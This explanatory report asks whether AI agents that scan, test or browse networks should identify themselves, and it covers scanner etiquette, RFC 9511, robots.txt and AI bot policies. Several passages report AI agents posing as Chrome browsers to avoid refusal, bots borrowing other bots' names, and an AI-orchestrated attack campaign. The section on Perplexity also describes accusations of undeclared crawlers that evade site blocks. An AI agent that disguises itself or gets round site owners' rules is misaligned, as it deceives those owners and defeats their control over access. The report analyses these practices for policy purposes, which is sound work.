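# Should autonomous AI agents that probe networks be required to identify themselves?

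## Network probing, AI agents and what it means to identify one

Network probing means sending unsolicited packets or requests to a computer to learn whether and how it responds. Researchers, security companies, government agencies and criminals all do it. AI agents now do it too, and in July 2026 some that carried no identification reached real systems. An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and could answer for it. Website owners, lawmakers and agent developers disagree about whether operators should have to make their agents recognisable to the systems they contact.

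Network probing is constant. In April 2025, Kempen, Mok and colleagues (2026, *A Multi-Cloud View of Internet Background Radiation*) rented 336 small machines from five cloud companies, set them never to reply, and recorded what arrived. They counted about 5.7 million packets a day, or roughly 17,000 per machine. *Analyzing Unsolicited Internet Traffic* (2026), citing earlier work, reports that scanning grew thirty-fold, from 11 million packets a day in 2015 to 345 million in 2024. Neither figure separates AI agents from ordinary scripts, and it would be hard to tell the two apart using only the packets.

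### What a server sees

A machine on the Internet has an IP address, a number that other machines use to reach it. A port is a second number, up to 65,535, that selects one program on that machine. Web servers usually listen on ports 80 and 443, and SSH, a service for logging in remotely, on port 22. According to *Port Scanning Overview*, part of the manual for the widely used scanning program Nmap, four numbers identify a connection: its source address and port, and its destination address and port.

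To open an ordinary connection, a client first sends a small packet called a SYN. Nmap's *Port Scanning Techniques* describes three possible results. If a program is listening on the port, the server replies with a SYN/ACK packet, and the port counts as open. A reset packet means that nothing is listening. No reply after several tries usually means that a firewall dropped the packet. The defender (whoever is responsible for the server's security) then has the source and destination addresses, the source and destination port numbers, and the time. An ordinary SYN packet has no field for the name of the software or person that sent it.

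Web requests can carry more identifying information. Once the connection is open, the client sends a line naming the page it wants, then a set of headers, which are labelled lines of extra information. The User-Agent header contains the "user-agent string", which names the client's software. ("User agent" long predates AI agents and means any client program, including an ordinary browser.) The From header holds an email address. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), the current specification of web requests, recommends that robots send this header so that a server's owner can contact the person responsible if the robot misbehaves. The 1996 text of HTTP/1.0 gave nearly the same advice, as reproduced in *From*, a page of the online encyclopedia Connected. But the client fills in both the User-Agent and From headers itself, and anyone can copy another program's user-agent string.

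A rule about HTTP headers can apply to a program that browses a website, but not to a scan that stops at the SYN packet, because such a scan never sends any HTTP headers.

### Scanning, testing and browsing

People use "probing" for activities that have little in common beyond the unexpected packet. The log extracts here are invented.

Scanning means contacting many addresses or ports to see what answers. A horizontal scan tries one port on many addresses, and a vertical scan tries many ports on one address. A firewall might record a horizontal scan like this:

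```
03:12:07  192.0.2.71:51844 -> 203.0.113.10:22  SYN  dropped
03:12:07  192.0.2.71:51844 -> 203.0.113.11:22  SYN  answered (SYN/ACK)
03:12:08  192.0.2.71:51844 -> 203.0.113.12:22  SYN  dropped
```

The defender can tell that one source tried the remote-login port on three neighbouring addresses within about a second, and that one machine answered. The defender can also look up who holds the source address. Kempen and colleagues did this with reverse DNS, which returns the name that the holder of an address has registered for it, and traced 5.9 million connection attempts to well-known scanning services such as Shodan, Censys and Shadowserver. Their machines received about 100 million packets over the whole period, so the recognisable scanners probably account for a small minority of the traffic, though attempts and packets are not quite the same unit.

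The log does not record the reason for the scan. Administrators scan their own networks to find services they should shut down, and attackers scan other people's to build an inventory to compare with their list of known exploits. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Whose packet is it anyway* notes that a significant number of well-meaning people and companies also scan strangers' systems for research or troubleshooting. The log also does not show whether an AI agent was involved, because an agent that runs Nmap sends the same packets as a person who types the same command.

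Testing concentrates on one system and looks for weaknesses. With the owner's permission it is a penetration test, an ordinary commercial service. Without permission the same requests may be the start of an attack. Web servers commonly log requests in the "combined" format, which, as the University of Cambridge's *Access logs* explains, adds the user-agent string and the referring page to a standard line of address, time, request and result:

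```
198.51.100.23 - - [14/Sep/2026:03:40:11 +0000] "GET /login HTTP/1.1" 200 4120 "-" "python-requests/2.32"
198.51.100.23 - - [14/Sep/2026:03:40:19 +0000] "GET /backup.zip HTTP/1.1" 404 196 "-" "python-requests/2.32"
198.51.100.23 - - [14/Sep/2026:03:40:42 +0000] "GET /item?id=7' HTTP/1.1" 500 812 "-" "python-requests/2.32"
198.51.100.23 - - [14/Sep/2026:03:41:30 +0000] "GET /item?id=7'' HTTP/1.1" 200 3377 "-" "python-requests/2.32"
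```

A defender can learn much more from these requests. The sender asked for a backup file that no page links to, and the server returned a 404 because it found no such file. The sender then put a quotation mark into an item number, a common way to check whether input reaches the database unfiltered. The server failed with a 500 error. The next request changed the input slightly, which suggests that the sender had read the error. The user-agent string names a common Python library, so the client is probably a program.

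An analyst can't tell from these lines what kind of program produced them. They could have come from a script with a prepared list of inputs, an AI agent, or a person running short commands by hand. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) model an attack by an AI agent in which the defender sees the requests that reach the target and any commands the attacker manages to run there, but not the attacker's model, machine or messages. The log also doesn't record whether anyone permitted the probing. That permission would be in a contract or an email, and an analyst on the night shift may not know that a colleague gave it.

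In this report, browsing means visiting a site on a user's behalf, to read it or to get something done there. The user is the person an agent acts for, who may not be the operator. For example, a company may run an agent that a customer asks to find a flight.

```
198.51.100.204 - - [14/Sep/2026:09:02:15 +0000] "GET /flights?from=LIS&to=OSL HTTP/1.1" 200 18233 "-" "Mozilla/5.0 (Windows NT 10.0; Win64; x64) [...] Chrome/150.0.0.0 Safari/537.36"
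198.51.100.204 - - [14/Sep/2026:09:02:21 +0000] "GET /flights/8841/seats HTTP/1.1" 200 9120 "/flights" "Mozilla/5.0 (Windows NT 10.0; Win64; x64) [...] Chrome/150.0.0.0 Safari/537.36"
```

A site owner can see that a visitor identifying itself as Chrome searched for flights from Lisbon to Oslo and then opened a seat map. The visitor could be a person, an agent driving a real browser, or a competitor's price scraper with a copied user-agent string. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 prominent agents. For 21 of them, it found no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. Seven had published stable user-agent strings and IP address ranges that sites could use to recognise them. Six explicitly used Chrome-like strings and home or local IP addresses. These counts reflect what developers document, since the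 index did not test how the agents behave.

Agents have a reason not to disclose that they are AI. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) compared how websites treat different declared identities and found that about one site in five refuses an agent that declares itself as AI. Most of those refusals disappeared when the agent claimed to be a browser. Under an identification requirement, many honest operators would therefore lose access that they now get by not disclosing that their agents are AI.

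### What an AI agent changes

Programs have scanned, tested and browsed for decades, so it is fair to ask why agents need separate treatment. Definitions of an agent vary, but they share a core. Chan, in *Visibility into AI Agents*, describes AI systems that pursue goals in the world under limited supervision. Staufer and colleagues required four properties before they would list a system:

- autonomy, meaning that it can do most of a task without continuous input from the user;
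- goal complexity, which they took in practice to mean at least three tool calls in a row without step-by-step instructions;
- direct interaction with its environment, including the ability to change things there;
- generality, the ability to handle vague instructions and new tasks.

The author of a fixed script decides beforehand what it will send and which addresses it will contact, or at least the rule for picking them, and can therefore describe it accurately before it runs. An agent's operator can describe the goal, but the model chooses targets and steps along the way, based on the responses it receives. The operator may learn of them afterwards from a log or a complaint. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the U.S. standards agency NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) raise the same difficulty for access control, asking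 how an organisation can give an agent only the permissions it needs when its required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

Google Cloud alerts customers when their AI agent starts scanning ports. The alert has low severity by default and, according to its instructions, the cause may be poor practice rather than malice. Google can raise the alert because it hosts the agent and knows which software is running, whereas the owner of the scanned machine sees only the SYN packets.

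The three activities are also harder to separate for an agent than for a script. An agent that a user sends to find a document might reach an error page and start guessing other addresses on the site. Its traffic would then look like testing, although nobody decided to test anything. If the operator had marked the agent's purpose at the start as "browsing for a user", that mark would now be wrong.

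### Five things an identity can state

Asking an AI agent to identify itself can mean asking for any of five statements. These statements are useful to different people, and some can be checked more fully than others.

1. **The client is automated.** This is the least an operator can disclose. It lets a site slow the client down, or leave it out of visitor statistics.
2. **The client is an AI agent.** Chan proposes an "agent identifier" for this, a sign by which people or programs can recognise that they are dealing with an agent, and then decline or take more care. It is separate from knowing whose client it is. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that a plain script can use an agent's authenticated identity just as well, so valid credentials do not show that a language model is taking part.
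3. **Who operates it.** When a probe causes trouble, the defender mostly wants someone to call. Vyncke (2023), in *Attribution of Internet Probes*, a document that suggests ways for researchers to label their measurement packets, ranks the contact above the nature of the probe and its purpose.
4. **For which user.** A shop may want to know that an agent acts for one of its customers, but the customer may not want every site to have their name. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) suggests a compromise: by default an agent would show that somebody has authorized it, without showing who.
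5. **For what purpose.** Examples are research, a security test, a purchase, or collecting text to train a model.

Each of these can be declared or verified. A declared identity is whatever the client states about itself, and anyone can copy it. A verified identity is one the receiver can check, for instance with a digital signature. In Web Bot Auth, a draft Internet standard, a bot signs its web requests and the site uses a registered public key to check the signature. Signatures work well for identifying who operates a client but do much less to establish its purpose, because a valid signature on the words "security research" proves who made the statement but not that it is true.

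Existing proposals combine the five differently, so two people who both favour "identification" can want quite different things from it. Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Agent-First Web*, want standard request headers for the agent's identity, the human it represents and its intent. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* calls for the agent's identity and its authorization, and treats purpose as part of a broader duty to stay within what the user delegated.

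Which statements are useful also depends on the activity. The recipient of a scan benefits most from knowing the operator's name and the scan's purpose, and often there is no separate user to name. A site that an agent browses may care mainly whether the agent is acting for a real customer. The decisive fact in testing is whether the owner agreed. None of the five statements establishes this, since a tester can disclose that it is an AI agent, who operates it and what its purpose is without having permission.

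### Norm, condition or legal duty

"Required", like "identify", can mean several things. The weakest requirement is a professional norm, which people follow because their peers expect it. Vyncke's document sets out such a norm. The Internet's main standards body approved it for publication, but only as information, and it assumes that mostly well-intentioned researchers will use it. It also warns recipients not to trust the labels blindly, since a malicious sender could put an innocent party's contact details on its probes.

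A site or network can go further and make identification a condition of access. Chan gives the example of a bank that accepts an agent only with a digital signature that uniquely identifies it. Amazon has tried to impose a similar condition on Comet, a browser agent from the AI search company Perplexity. Staufer and colleagues report that Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity justifies ignoring the rules that sites publish for crawlers by arguing that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch pages for a user. If the comparison holds, a site has no more reason to demand a label from the agent than from the person who sent it. Enforcement is a separate problem, because a site that requires signatures from agents but admits ordinary browsers without them has to recognise agents that pose as browsers.

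A legal duty applies whether or not the site has asked for anything, and a public authority can punish a breach. One example is the *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives that has not become law. Its definition of a bot includes AI agents and scanning software. It would forbid using a bot that fails to disclose its identity and purpose where the access is likely to damage or burden a site's operation, with civil penalties of up to $53,000 per violation. Such a law would be much easier to enforce against companies with an address and assets than against an anonymous attacker abroad, or against what Chan calls decentralised deployment, where people run agents on their own hardware without a company that could attach the identifier.

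Should the operators of AI agents that scan, test or browse have to identify those agents to the systems they contact? If so, which of the five statements should they have to make, what proof should they have to give, and should the requirement be a norm, a condition set by each site, or a law? Any answer has to take into account that some attackers will ignore the requirement whatever form it takes.

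## How Internet scanners identify themselves

People who scan the whole Internet for research follow an etiquette, and most of it goes back to August 2013. In that month Zakir Durumeric, Eric Wustrow and J. Alex Halderman published ZMap, a free scanner. According to ZMap's *About the Project*, it can survey every IPv4 address (the older and still common kind, about four billion in all) in under 45 minutes from a single machine. Nobody can ask that many owners for permission first, and the owners have no standard way to announce, at the level of packets, that they want no scans. The three authors therefore published recommendations along with the tool:

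- Coordinate with the administrators of the local network, who may get the complaints, and check that the scan will not overwhelm that network or its provider.
- Explain the scan on a web page at the scanning address, and give the address a DNS name that shows what it is for.
- Offer a simple way to opt out, and honour requests promptly.
- Scan no more widely or often than the research needs, and spread the packets over time or over several source addresses.

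The ZMap researchers followed their own advice by serving a short page about the project from their scanning addresses and giving those addresses names beginning with "researchscan" under their university's domain. ZMap also visits addresses in random order, so even at full speed a block of 256 neighbouring addresses receives only about one packet every ten seconds. In a year of about 200 scans, the researchers received 145 responses, 15 of them hostile. Most of the rest were civil requests for exclusion or warnings that a machine at the university might be infected. The researchers excluded 0.11% of the public address space, about half of it at the request of two Internet providers. The small number of objections doesn't show that everyone else approved, since an administrator can block a scanner at the firewall without writing to anyone.

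ZMap also marks its packets. Every IP packet has an identification number, which ZMap sets to 54321 by default. Griffioen, Koursiounis and colleagues (2024), in *Have you SYN me?*, used this number and similar quirks of other tools to work out which software had sent the scans they recorded. The mark identifies the tool but not the person using it. Users can remove it by changing the code, and many apparently have. Four common tools accounted for over 95% of scanning traffic in 2022 but only 39% in 2024, and Griffioen and colleagues attribute the drop partly to scanning organisations that no longer use the ZMap version with the fixed number.

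### What scanning services publish about themselves

*Identifying and differentiating acknowledged scanners in network traffic* (Collins, Hussain and Schwab, 2023) calls a scanner "acknowledged" if its operator engages with the community, at least through a public website. Some operators also publish their source addresses and keep opt-out lists.

A scanning machine at the Georgia Institute of Technology follows the 2013 etiquette in its simplest form by hosting its own *Opt-Out Page*, which explains that the machine regularly scans the entire Internet for research and gives an email address for exclusions. Microsoft's page for its own Internet-wide scanning lists the source IP ranges so that anyone can block the traffic at a firewall. Microsoft asks people who prefer to opt out by email to show that the addresses are theirs.

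Censys, a company that sells a searchable index of Internet-connected devices, publishes more about how to identify its scans than most scanners do. Its *Opt Out of Data Collection* lists 20 address ranges that its scans come from and a user-agent string containing the name "CensysInspect". Owners can ask to be excluded by writing from the contact address listed in WHOIS, the public register of who holds a domain or a block of addresses, or by sending documents that prove ownership. Censys will not exclude cloud-hosting addresses because they change hands too often, so a small business that rents a cloud server can't opt out, though it can still block the scans.

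This arrangement works in ordinary cases. In July 2026 an administrator posted on Censys's forum, under the title *Excluding Censys asm scanners for my Organization*, that Censys was scanning their organisation's systems. The administrator had found the CensysInspect name and two source addresses in a log. Both addresses fall within the ranges Censys now lists, so the name was very likely genuine. A Censys employee replied with a link to the opt-out page.

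Checking a scanner's address against its operator's public list works only if the list is accurate. *Scans from previously unpublished IP ranges* (2026), a Censys notice reposted by API Evangelist, says an error caused new scans to come from ranges missing from the public list. Until Censys added them, a defender who checked the list would have mistaken real Censys traffic for an impostor's. Third-party blocklists can also conflict with a scanner's label. NERD, a database of IP address reputations, tags one Censys address as a research scanner but also records that it appeared on a blocklist of addresses performing SSH attacks in September and October 2025.

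Shodan, an older competitor, has disclosed less about its scanners. A 2022 list from the firewall project IPFire shows that many of them have reverse DNS names ending in "shodan.io". *Revealing the Black Box of Device Search Engine* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on Shodan's other practices. It covers Censys, Shodan and two Chinese services, FOFA and ZoomEye, between March 2023 and March 2024. Most of these services did not disclose their addresses, so the researchers looked for servers that repeat a visitor's IP address in their reply, for example in an error message. When a search engine scans such a server and publishes the reply, it can publish its own address too. The researchers collected 1,407 scanner addresses this way and observed the scanners' behavior using 28 honeypots, decoy machines that record whatever reaches them.

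Of the four scanning services that Wu and colleagues studied, only Censys offered an opt-out. Most concealed their identity in the user-agent string, and defenders also could not recognise FOFA or ZoomEye from a web page at the scanning address, WHOIS, reverse DNS or a public list. FOFA typically changed its addresses every three months, and Wu and colleagues suspect it did so to avoid blocklists. The ZMap recommendations include spreading a scan over several addresses as a courtesy, but this is courteous only if the operator discloses those addresses.

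Wu and colleagues also compared the scanners' behavior with what harmless scanning would require. They judged that all four services made excessive attempts to log in anonymously, retrieve system details and list the contents of databases. Censys states that it never attempts to bypass authentication, which could also be true because a server that accepts anonymous logins has no barrier to bypass. Still, a defender who correctly identifies Censys learns whom to contact but little about how far the scan will go.

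### RFC 9511 and the probing.txt file

A defender who wanted to know who was behind a scan used to piece the answer together from WHOIS, reverse DNS and third-party data, as SANS Internet Storm Center describes. Vyncke's document on probe attribution, published in November 2023 as RFC 9511, proposes a fixed place to look. (The Internet's standards body publishes its documents as numbered RFCs.) The operator puts a short text file called probing.txt on a web server, under the path "/.well-known/". For a university survey of remote-login servers, the file might look like this:

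```
# Canonical URI
Canonical: https://scan7.example.net/.well-known/probing.txt
# Contact address
Contact: mailto:scan-team@example.net
# Validity
Expires: 2027-03-31T23:59:59Z
# Languages
Preferred-Languages: en, pt
# Probes description
Description: Survey of SSH servers. One SYN packet to TCP port 22 per IPv4 address. Email us to opt out.
```

Four of the fields come from security.txt, a file format for publishing where to report a vulnerability. Canonical is the file's proper address, Contact lists whom to reach, Expires is the date after which nobody should rely on the file, and Preferred-Languages lists the languages the contact reads. RFC 9511 adds Description, a single line about the measurement. The Canonical field confused at least one reviewer of Vyncke's draft, who asked why the example pointed to measurement.txt when the well-known name was probing.txt. The published RFC still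 has that example, but the sample above uses probing.txt throughout.

Suppose a firewall log shows 192.0.2.71 trying port 22 on three neighbouring addresses at night. The defender could proceed as follows:

1. Ask DNS which name belongs to 192.0.2.71. The answer is scan7.example.net.
2. Look that name up in the other direction and check that it leads back to 192.0.2.71.
3. Fetch probing.txt from the well-known path at scan7.example.net. If the address had no name, the defender would put the bare address into the link instead.
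4. Check that the file has not expired, and compare the description with the log. One SYN packet per address on port 22 fits.
5. Close the alert, or write to the contact and ask for an exclusion.

The second step is an addition to the RFC's procedure. Whoever controls the reverse DNS for an address can enter any name there, including the name of a university that has nothing to do with the scan. Without the check, a defender could fetch the university's genuine file and blame the wrong people. An earlier draft, the IETF's *Probes Attribution* (2023), warned that the web server's certificate might fail verification if the bare address is used in step 3.

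All of this happens after the scan, using saved packets, so neither the defender nor the networks in between have to change their equipment. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre uses a similar method when it scans British systems for vulnerabilities, putting the address of its information page in reverse DNS.

### A link inside the packet

RFC 9511 describes a second method, in which the operator puts a link in the probe itself. The link can lead to the probing.txt file, or it can be an email address or phone number. It can go in the data field of a ping, or in the payload of a UDP or TCP packet if no higher-level protocol is using that space. In IPv6, the newer version of the Internet's addressing system, it can also go in padding in an optional header. The link should start at the first byte and end with a zero byte, so that an analyst can tell where it stops.

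In one of the RFC's examples, a SYN packet carries "mailto:lab@example.net" and the closing zero, a total of 23 bytes. SYN packets normally carry no data, but scanners can add it with existing tools. The SANS Internet Storm Center notes that Nmap has an option for adding data of the user's choice to its packets.

The RFC offers both the file and the in-packet link because each works in situations where the other fails. A file found through the source address is easy to set up and doesn't change the probe. But an operator can't always put a web server behind that address. Several machines may share it, it may change, or the probe may leave from someone else's connection. Probes in the RIPE Atlas measurement network, for example, use addresses that the researchers don't own. An in-packet link works in all these cases, but it can distort the measurement, because labelled packets may be dropped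 where ordinary ones would get through. Networks may discard SYN packets that contain data, and Linux has discarded packets with anything unusual in the IPv6 padding since version 3.5.

The RFC's warning about forged contact details applies most to the link inside a packet, because the link is not authenticated. A recipient who cannot confirm the information should treat the traffic as unlabeled. Operators should give a group mailbox rather than a personal address, since anyone on the packet's route can read the link. Recipients should also be wary of links in the file itself.

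Defenders can use both routes together as a modest check. If the link in the packet leads to scan7.example.net and reverse DNS gives the same name for the source address, the two support each other. If reverse DNS gives the name of an unrelated hosting company, the defender should ignore the link. This check works for most scans because, as Griffioen and colleagues note, anyone who wants to see the replies has to scan from an address where they can receive them. It would not stop someone who only wants to frame a third party, because that person doesn't need the replies and can forge the source address too. A cryptographic signature would be much stronger evidence, but the existing schemes cover only web requests.

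Vyncke also argues that the labels create no new way to overload a server, since nobody expects recipients to look them up automatically. That argument would weaken if a law required the labels, because defenders would then have good reason to automate the lookup. A forged link sent to millions of machines could then direct many of them to the same web server.

### How much scanning comes from acknowledged scanners

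The share of scanning that comes from acknowledged scanners depends heavily on whether one counts packets or senders. In *Aggressive Internet-Wide Scanners*, Anand, Dainotti and colleagues (2023) monitored about 475,000 unused addresses from January 2021 to October 2022. Most traffic to such addresses is scanning, because nobody has an ordinary reason to contact them. The researchers called a source aggressive if it reached at least a tenth of the monitored addresses in one scan. To find the acknowledged scanners among these sources, they used a public list of addresses from 36 organisations that disclose their intentions, then searched reverse DNS for keywords taken from the names of the listed addresses.

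In 2021, about 159,000 addresses were scanning aggressively, and 4,706 of them belonged to acknowledged scanners, whose operators identify themselves. These made up 3% of the addresses but sent 20.4% of the aggressive scanners' packets. In 2022 their share was 24.1%, or about 16% of all packets the monitored addresses received. The public list of acknowledged scanners matched only 766 of the 4,706 addresses, and reverse DNS identified most of the others. A rule that relied on published address lists alone would therefore have missed most of the scanners that were willing to identify themselves.

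Griffioen and colleagues recorded scans of about 71,500 unused addresses for one or two months in each year from 2015 to 2024. They counted a scanner as "institutional" if the organisation running it says publicly that it scans, and used labels from GreyNoise, a company that records and classifies Internet scanning. Institutional scanners made up 0.16% of sources and 7.45% of scans, but sent 32.63% of packets. A handful of organisations accounted for nearly all of this traffic. Their share of packets across the whole Internet is probably lower, because the host network had blocked two ports since 2016, including the one for Telnet, an old remote-login service that botnets scan heavily.

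These studies suggest that between a sixth and a third of scanning packets come from operators who acknowledge their scanning, but that these operators account for very few of the individual senders. Neither figure measures the use of probing.txt, because Anand and colleagues' data are older than the RFC and Griffioen and colleagues relied on GreyNoise's labels.

Even scanners that appear harmless don't usually identify themselves. Kasama, Endo and colleagues (2025), in *Please Stop Knocking on My Door*, identified 46 scanning organisations in traffic to unused addresses. Nearly 70% of the scanners that they judged to be conducting surveys did not reveal their identity. About half of those with identifiable owners had no effective opt-out, and only seven confirmed that an opt-out request came from a legitimate administrator. Without this check, an attacker could ask a security service to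 stop scanning a victim's network, and the service would no longer notice the weaknesses there.

Defenders and researchers mostly use the labels to filter out the labeled traffic. In a report on the second half of 2025, GreyNoise counted 2.97 billion malicious sessions from 3.8 million addresses, after excluding known benign scanners. Kempen and colleagues checked their method for telling scans from other background traffic against blocklists and the Internet Storm Center's list of research scanners. Collins and colleagues found that acknowledged scanners look for services on significantly different ports from other scanners, so an analyst who includes them may misjudge what attackers are looking for. The same lists make it easy to block scanners that identify themselves, which leaves gaps in the data those scanners collect.

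None of these figures separates out AI agents, and the evidence on scanning by agents is mainly individual cases. GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild* describes an AI-orchestrated campaign against PaperCut, a print-management program, on 31 August 2026. GreyNoise had been tracking the source address since early July for attacks on other products. It also investigated break-ins at Check Point security servers, which it observed until early November 2026. It wrote that it believed the attacker had used language models and agents for vulnerability scanning, among other things, though it had also seen a person typing commands. This is an expert judgement about one intruder, so it can't show how common such scanning is. Stronger evidence comes from a campaign cited by Pasquini and colleagues, in which the security company Palo Alto Networks identified the model and the agent software from logs and configuration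 files that the attacker had left exposed.

### What carries over to AI agents

The parts of this etiquette that concern the source of the traffic also work well for AI agents. A company that runs agents from its own fixed addresses can name those addresses in DNS, publish a probing.txt file and make sure that someone reads the contact mailbox before any agent picks a target. This would give defenders a contact. If the company also logs what its agents do, it can answer a complaint that gives a time and an address.

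This kind of description works poorly for AI agents. A researcher using ZMap can use the file to state the port and the number of packets, but an agent's operator may know neither in advance. An honest description would then be something like "agents carrying out tasks for our customers". Almost any log entry would fit that description, so a defender would learn nothing by comparing the two. Acknowledged scanners are also easy to recognise because, as Collins and colleagues found, they scan predictably and from a limited set of addresses. An agent could keep to a limited set of addresses, but its scanning would be much less predictable.

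An opt-out doesn't require a list of targets, because it lists only the addresses to avoid. A ZMap user removes these addresses before the scan begins, but an agent's operator would have to check each destination when the agent tries to contact it. This check is most reliable in a gateway outside the model's control, because a model can fail to follow an instruction in its prompt. The number of operators is a larger difficulty. A network owner could write to the 46 organisations that Kasama and colleagues found, though it would be tedious. If thousands of companies and individuals ran agents that scan, the owner could not write to all of them, and opting out would need some kind of shared register.

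Limits on the amount of scanning partly apply to AI agents. An operator can cap the number of packets an agent sends per second and warn its hosting provider that complaints may come. But nobody can say in advance how much scanning a task needs if the agent decides during the task whether to scan at all.

Many agents also run on users' own computers or in shared cloud services, where IP addresses change or are shared. RFC 9511 recommends putting a link inside the packet in such cases. For a scan, the operator could tell the agent to use Nmap's option for extra data, but the agent writes its own commands and may leave the option out. When an agent tests or browses a website, the link usually can't go inside the packet this way because the web request already fills that space, so the operator has to put any label in the request's headers.

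## Robots.txt and the names bots give themselves

An agent that browses a website can include a label in its request headers, and the label site owners use most is the user-agent string. Site owners write rules for bots, by name, in a text file called robots.txt. Martijn Koster came up with the file in 1994 after crawlers (programs that fetch pages automatically, usually by following links) overwhelmed his website, according to *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*, a workshop paper for the IETF, the Internet's main standards body. Search engines adopted the idea, and it remained an informal standard until the IETF published *RFC 9309* by Koster, Illyes and colleagues in 2022.

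### How a bot applies the file

The file consists of groups. Each group starts with one or more bot names, followed by paths that bots with those names may or may not fetch. A bot that follows RFC 9309 first downloads the file and then works through it:

1. It looks for groups with its own name, ignoring upper and lower case, and merges them if there are several.
2. If it finds none, it uses the group marked with an asterisk. If that is missing too, no rules apply.
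3. It compares the paths in its group with the start of the path it wants to fetch. If several match, the longest one decides.
4. If none match, it may fetch the page.

A bot may fetch anything on a site if the server replies that robots.txt doesn't exist, but it must treat the whole site as closed if a server error prevents it from reading the file.

Here is an invented file for a professional association:

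```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: Claude-User
Disallow: /members/
Allow: /members/help/

User-agent: *
Disallow: /members/
Disallow: /search
```

GPTBot is the crawler OpenAI uses to collect training data. The first group names GPTBot and disallows any path that begins with a slash. Every path does, so GPTBot may fetch only robots.txt itself.

Claude-User is the name Anthropic's software sends when it fetches a page for someone using Claude. Both rules in its group match /members/help/fees.html, but the "allow" path is longer (14 characters to 9), so Claude-User may fetch the page. It may not fetch /members/list.html. It may use /search, even though the last group forbids it, because a bot with its own group ignores the asterisk group. To keep Claude-User out of the search page, an owner would have to repeat the /search rule in Claude-User's group.

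Suppose an agent drives an ordinary browser and sends the user-agent string of Chrome on Windows. If its developer built it to follow the protocol, it obeys the asterisk group and stays out of both sections. But ordinary browsers don't read robots.txt, and an agent that works like one probably won't either. The owner can't write a group for this agent without knowing its name.

The server gives every bot the same robots.txt file, and each bot looks for the rules that match its own name. A rule for GPTBot therefore works only if OpenAI's software calls itself GPTBot and OpenAI chooses to obey. A site owner can also set the server to refuse any request with "GPTBot" in the user-agent string. This works even if the bot ignores robots.txt, but only if it gives its real name.

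Koster and colleagues write that robots.txt rules "are not a form of access authorization", and they recommend real access controls, such as a password, for anything private. They also warn that the file is public, so listing a private path reveals it to everyone. Someone looking for weaknesses could use the file as a list of places to try.

### Dropped and borrowed names

Changing a user-agent string usually takes one setting or one line of code. An operator can remove its bot's name so that the bot looks like a human visitor, or use the name of another bot that sites allow.

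Comet, the Perplexity browser that Amazon took to court, shows how an AI agent can go unnamed without deliberately disguising itself. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) explains that Comet appears to request pages from the user's own computer and sends Chrome's user-agent string because it is built on the same open-source code. A rule against Perplexity's named bots therefore wouldn't affect it. *AI Pulse How AI Bots Surface Your Content*, from the network company Akamai, reports that "evasive scrapers" generate nearly three times as much traffic as AI bots on its network. TollBit and Akamai both sell bot-control services to websites, so they gain if site owners worry about this traffic.

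There is some independent evidence that bots use other bots' names. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, examined about 40 days of traffic to 36 websites at Duke University. When over 90% of a bot's requests came from one network, they treated the rest as probable fakes. They found suspected fakes using the names of 18 bots, including 33 of the 9,103 requests under Googlebot's name and 381 of the 15,132 under that of Baiduspider, the crawler of the Chinese search engine Baidu. The true numbers may be higher, because the university had already filtered out some impostors, or lower, because a company can use more than one network.

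### Is fetching a page for one user crawling?

RFC 9309 defines crawlers as automated clients and gives search engines as an example. It contains no rule for software, such as ChatGPT, that fetches a page because a person has just asked about it. AI companies disagree about whether robots.txt applies to these requests.

Perplexity's *Agents or Bots?* (2025) argues that robots.txt doesn't apply to an assistant fetching pages for a user. It says a crawler visits millions of pages whether or not anyone has asked for them, whereas an assistant fetches only the pages it needs to answer a question. Perplexity adds that it neither stores these pages nor trains on them. It compares its assistant to Google's "user-triggered fetchers", which also put the user's request ahead of robots.txt, and argues that treating every automated tool as suspect would "criminalize email clients and web browsers".

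*Fetch, Read, Reuse*, by Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), counters that the page goes to software rather than to the user, which arguably puts the fetch under robots.txt. Their measurements also make some assistants look less like human readers. xAI's software sent a median of six requests for a single question, and repeated requests from automatic clients were the problem that led Koster to propose robots.txt. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI answered one customer's question from a page they had fetched for another, so a fetch "for one user" can serve many, much like a search engine's stored copy. Chen and colleagues did not run this test on Perplexity. Perplexity's argument is convincing for an assistant that fetches one page for one person and then discards it, but much less so for a service that keeps the page.

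The companies' stated policies differ most on these user-triggered fetches. OpenAI writes in its documentation that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User, because a user starts the action. According to Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, Perplexity generally ignores the file for the same reason, while Anthropic promises that all three of its bots will respect it.

| Company | Training | Search | Fetches for a user |
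|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot: sites can opt out | OAI-SearchBot: sites can opt out | ChatGPT-User: rules "may not apply" |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot: follows the file | Claude-SearchBot: follows the file | Claude-User: follows the file |
| Perplexity | No separate crawler known | PerplexityBot: Kim and colleagues found no promise to comply in 2025 | Perplexity-User: generally ignores the file |
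| Google | Google-Extended: sites can opt out | Googlebot: sites can opt out, but leave Google's search results | Puts the user's request first, according to Perplexity |

Chen and colleagues found that xAI's documentation does not state a policy either way.

These policies can change. OpenAI once promised in its documentation that all three of its bots would follow robots.txt. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that OpenAI later removed ChatGPT-User from that promise. Site owners who had relied on the promise lost its protection without changing anything on their sites.

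### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

In August 2025 Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for many websites, accused Perplexity of hiding its crawling. Customers had complained that Perplexity could still access their content after they had disallowed its bots in robots.txt and blocked both of its declared names, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User, at the firewall. Corral, Singhal and colleagues describe Cloudflare's test in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*.

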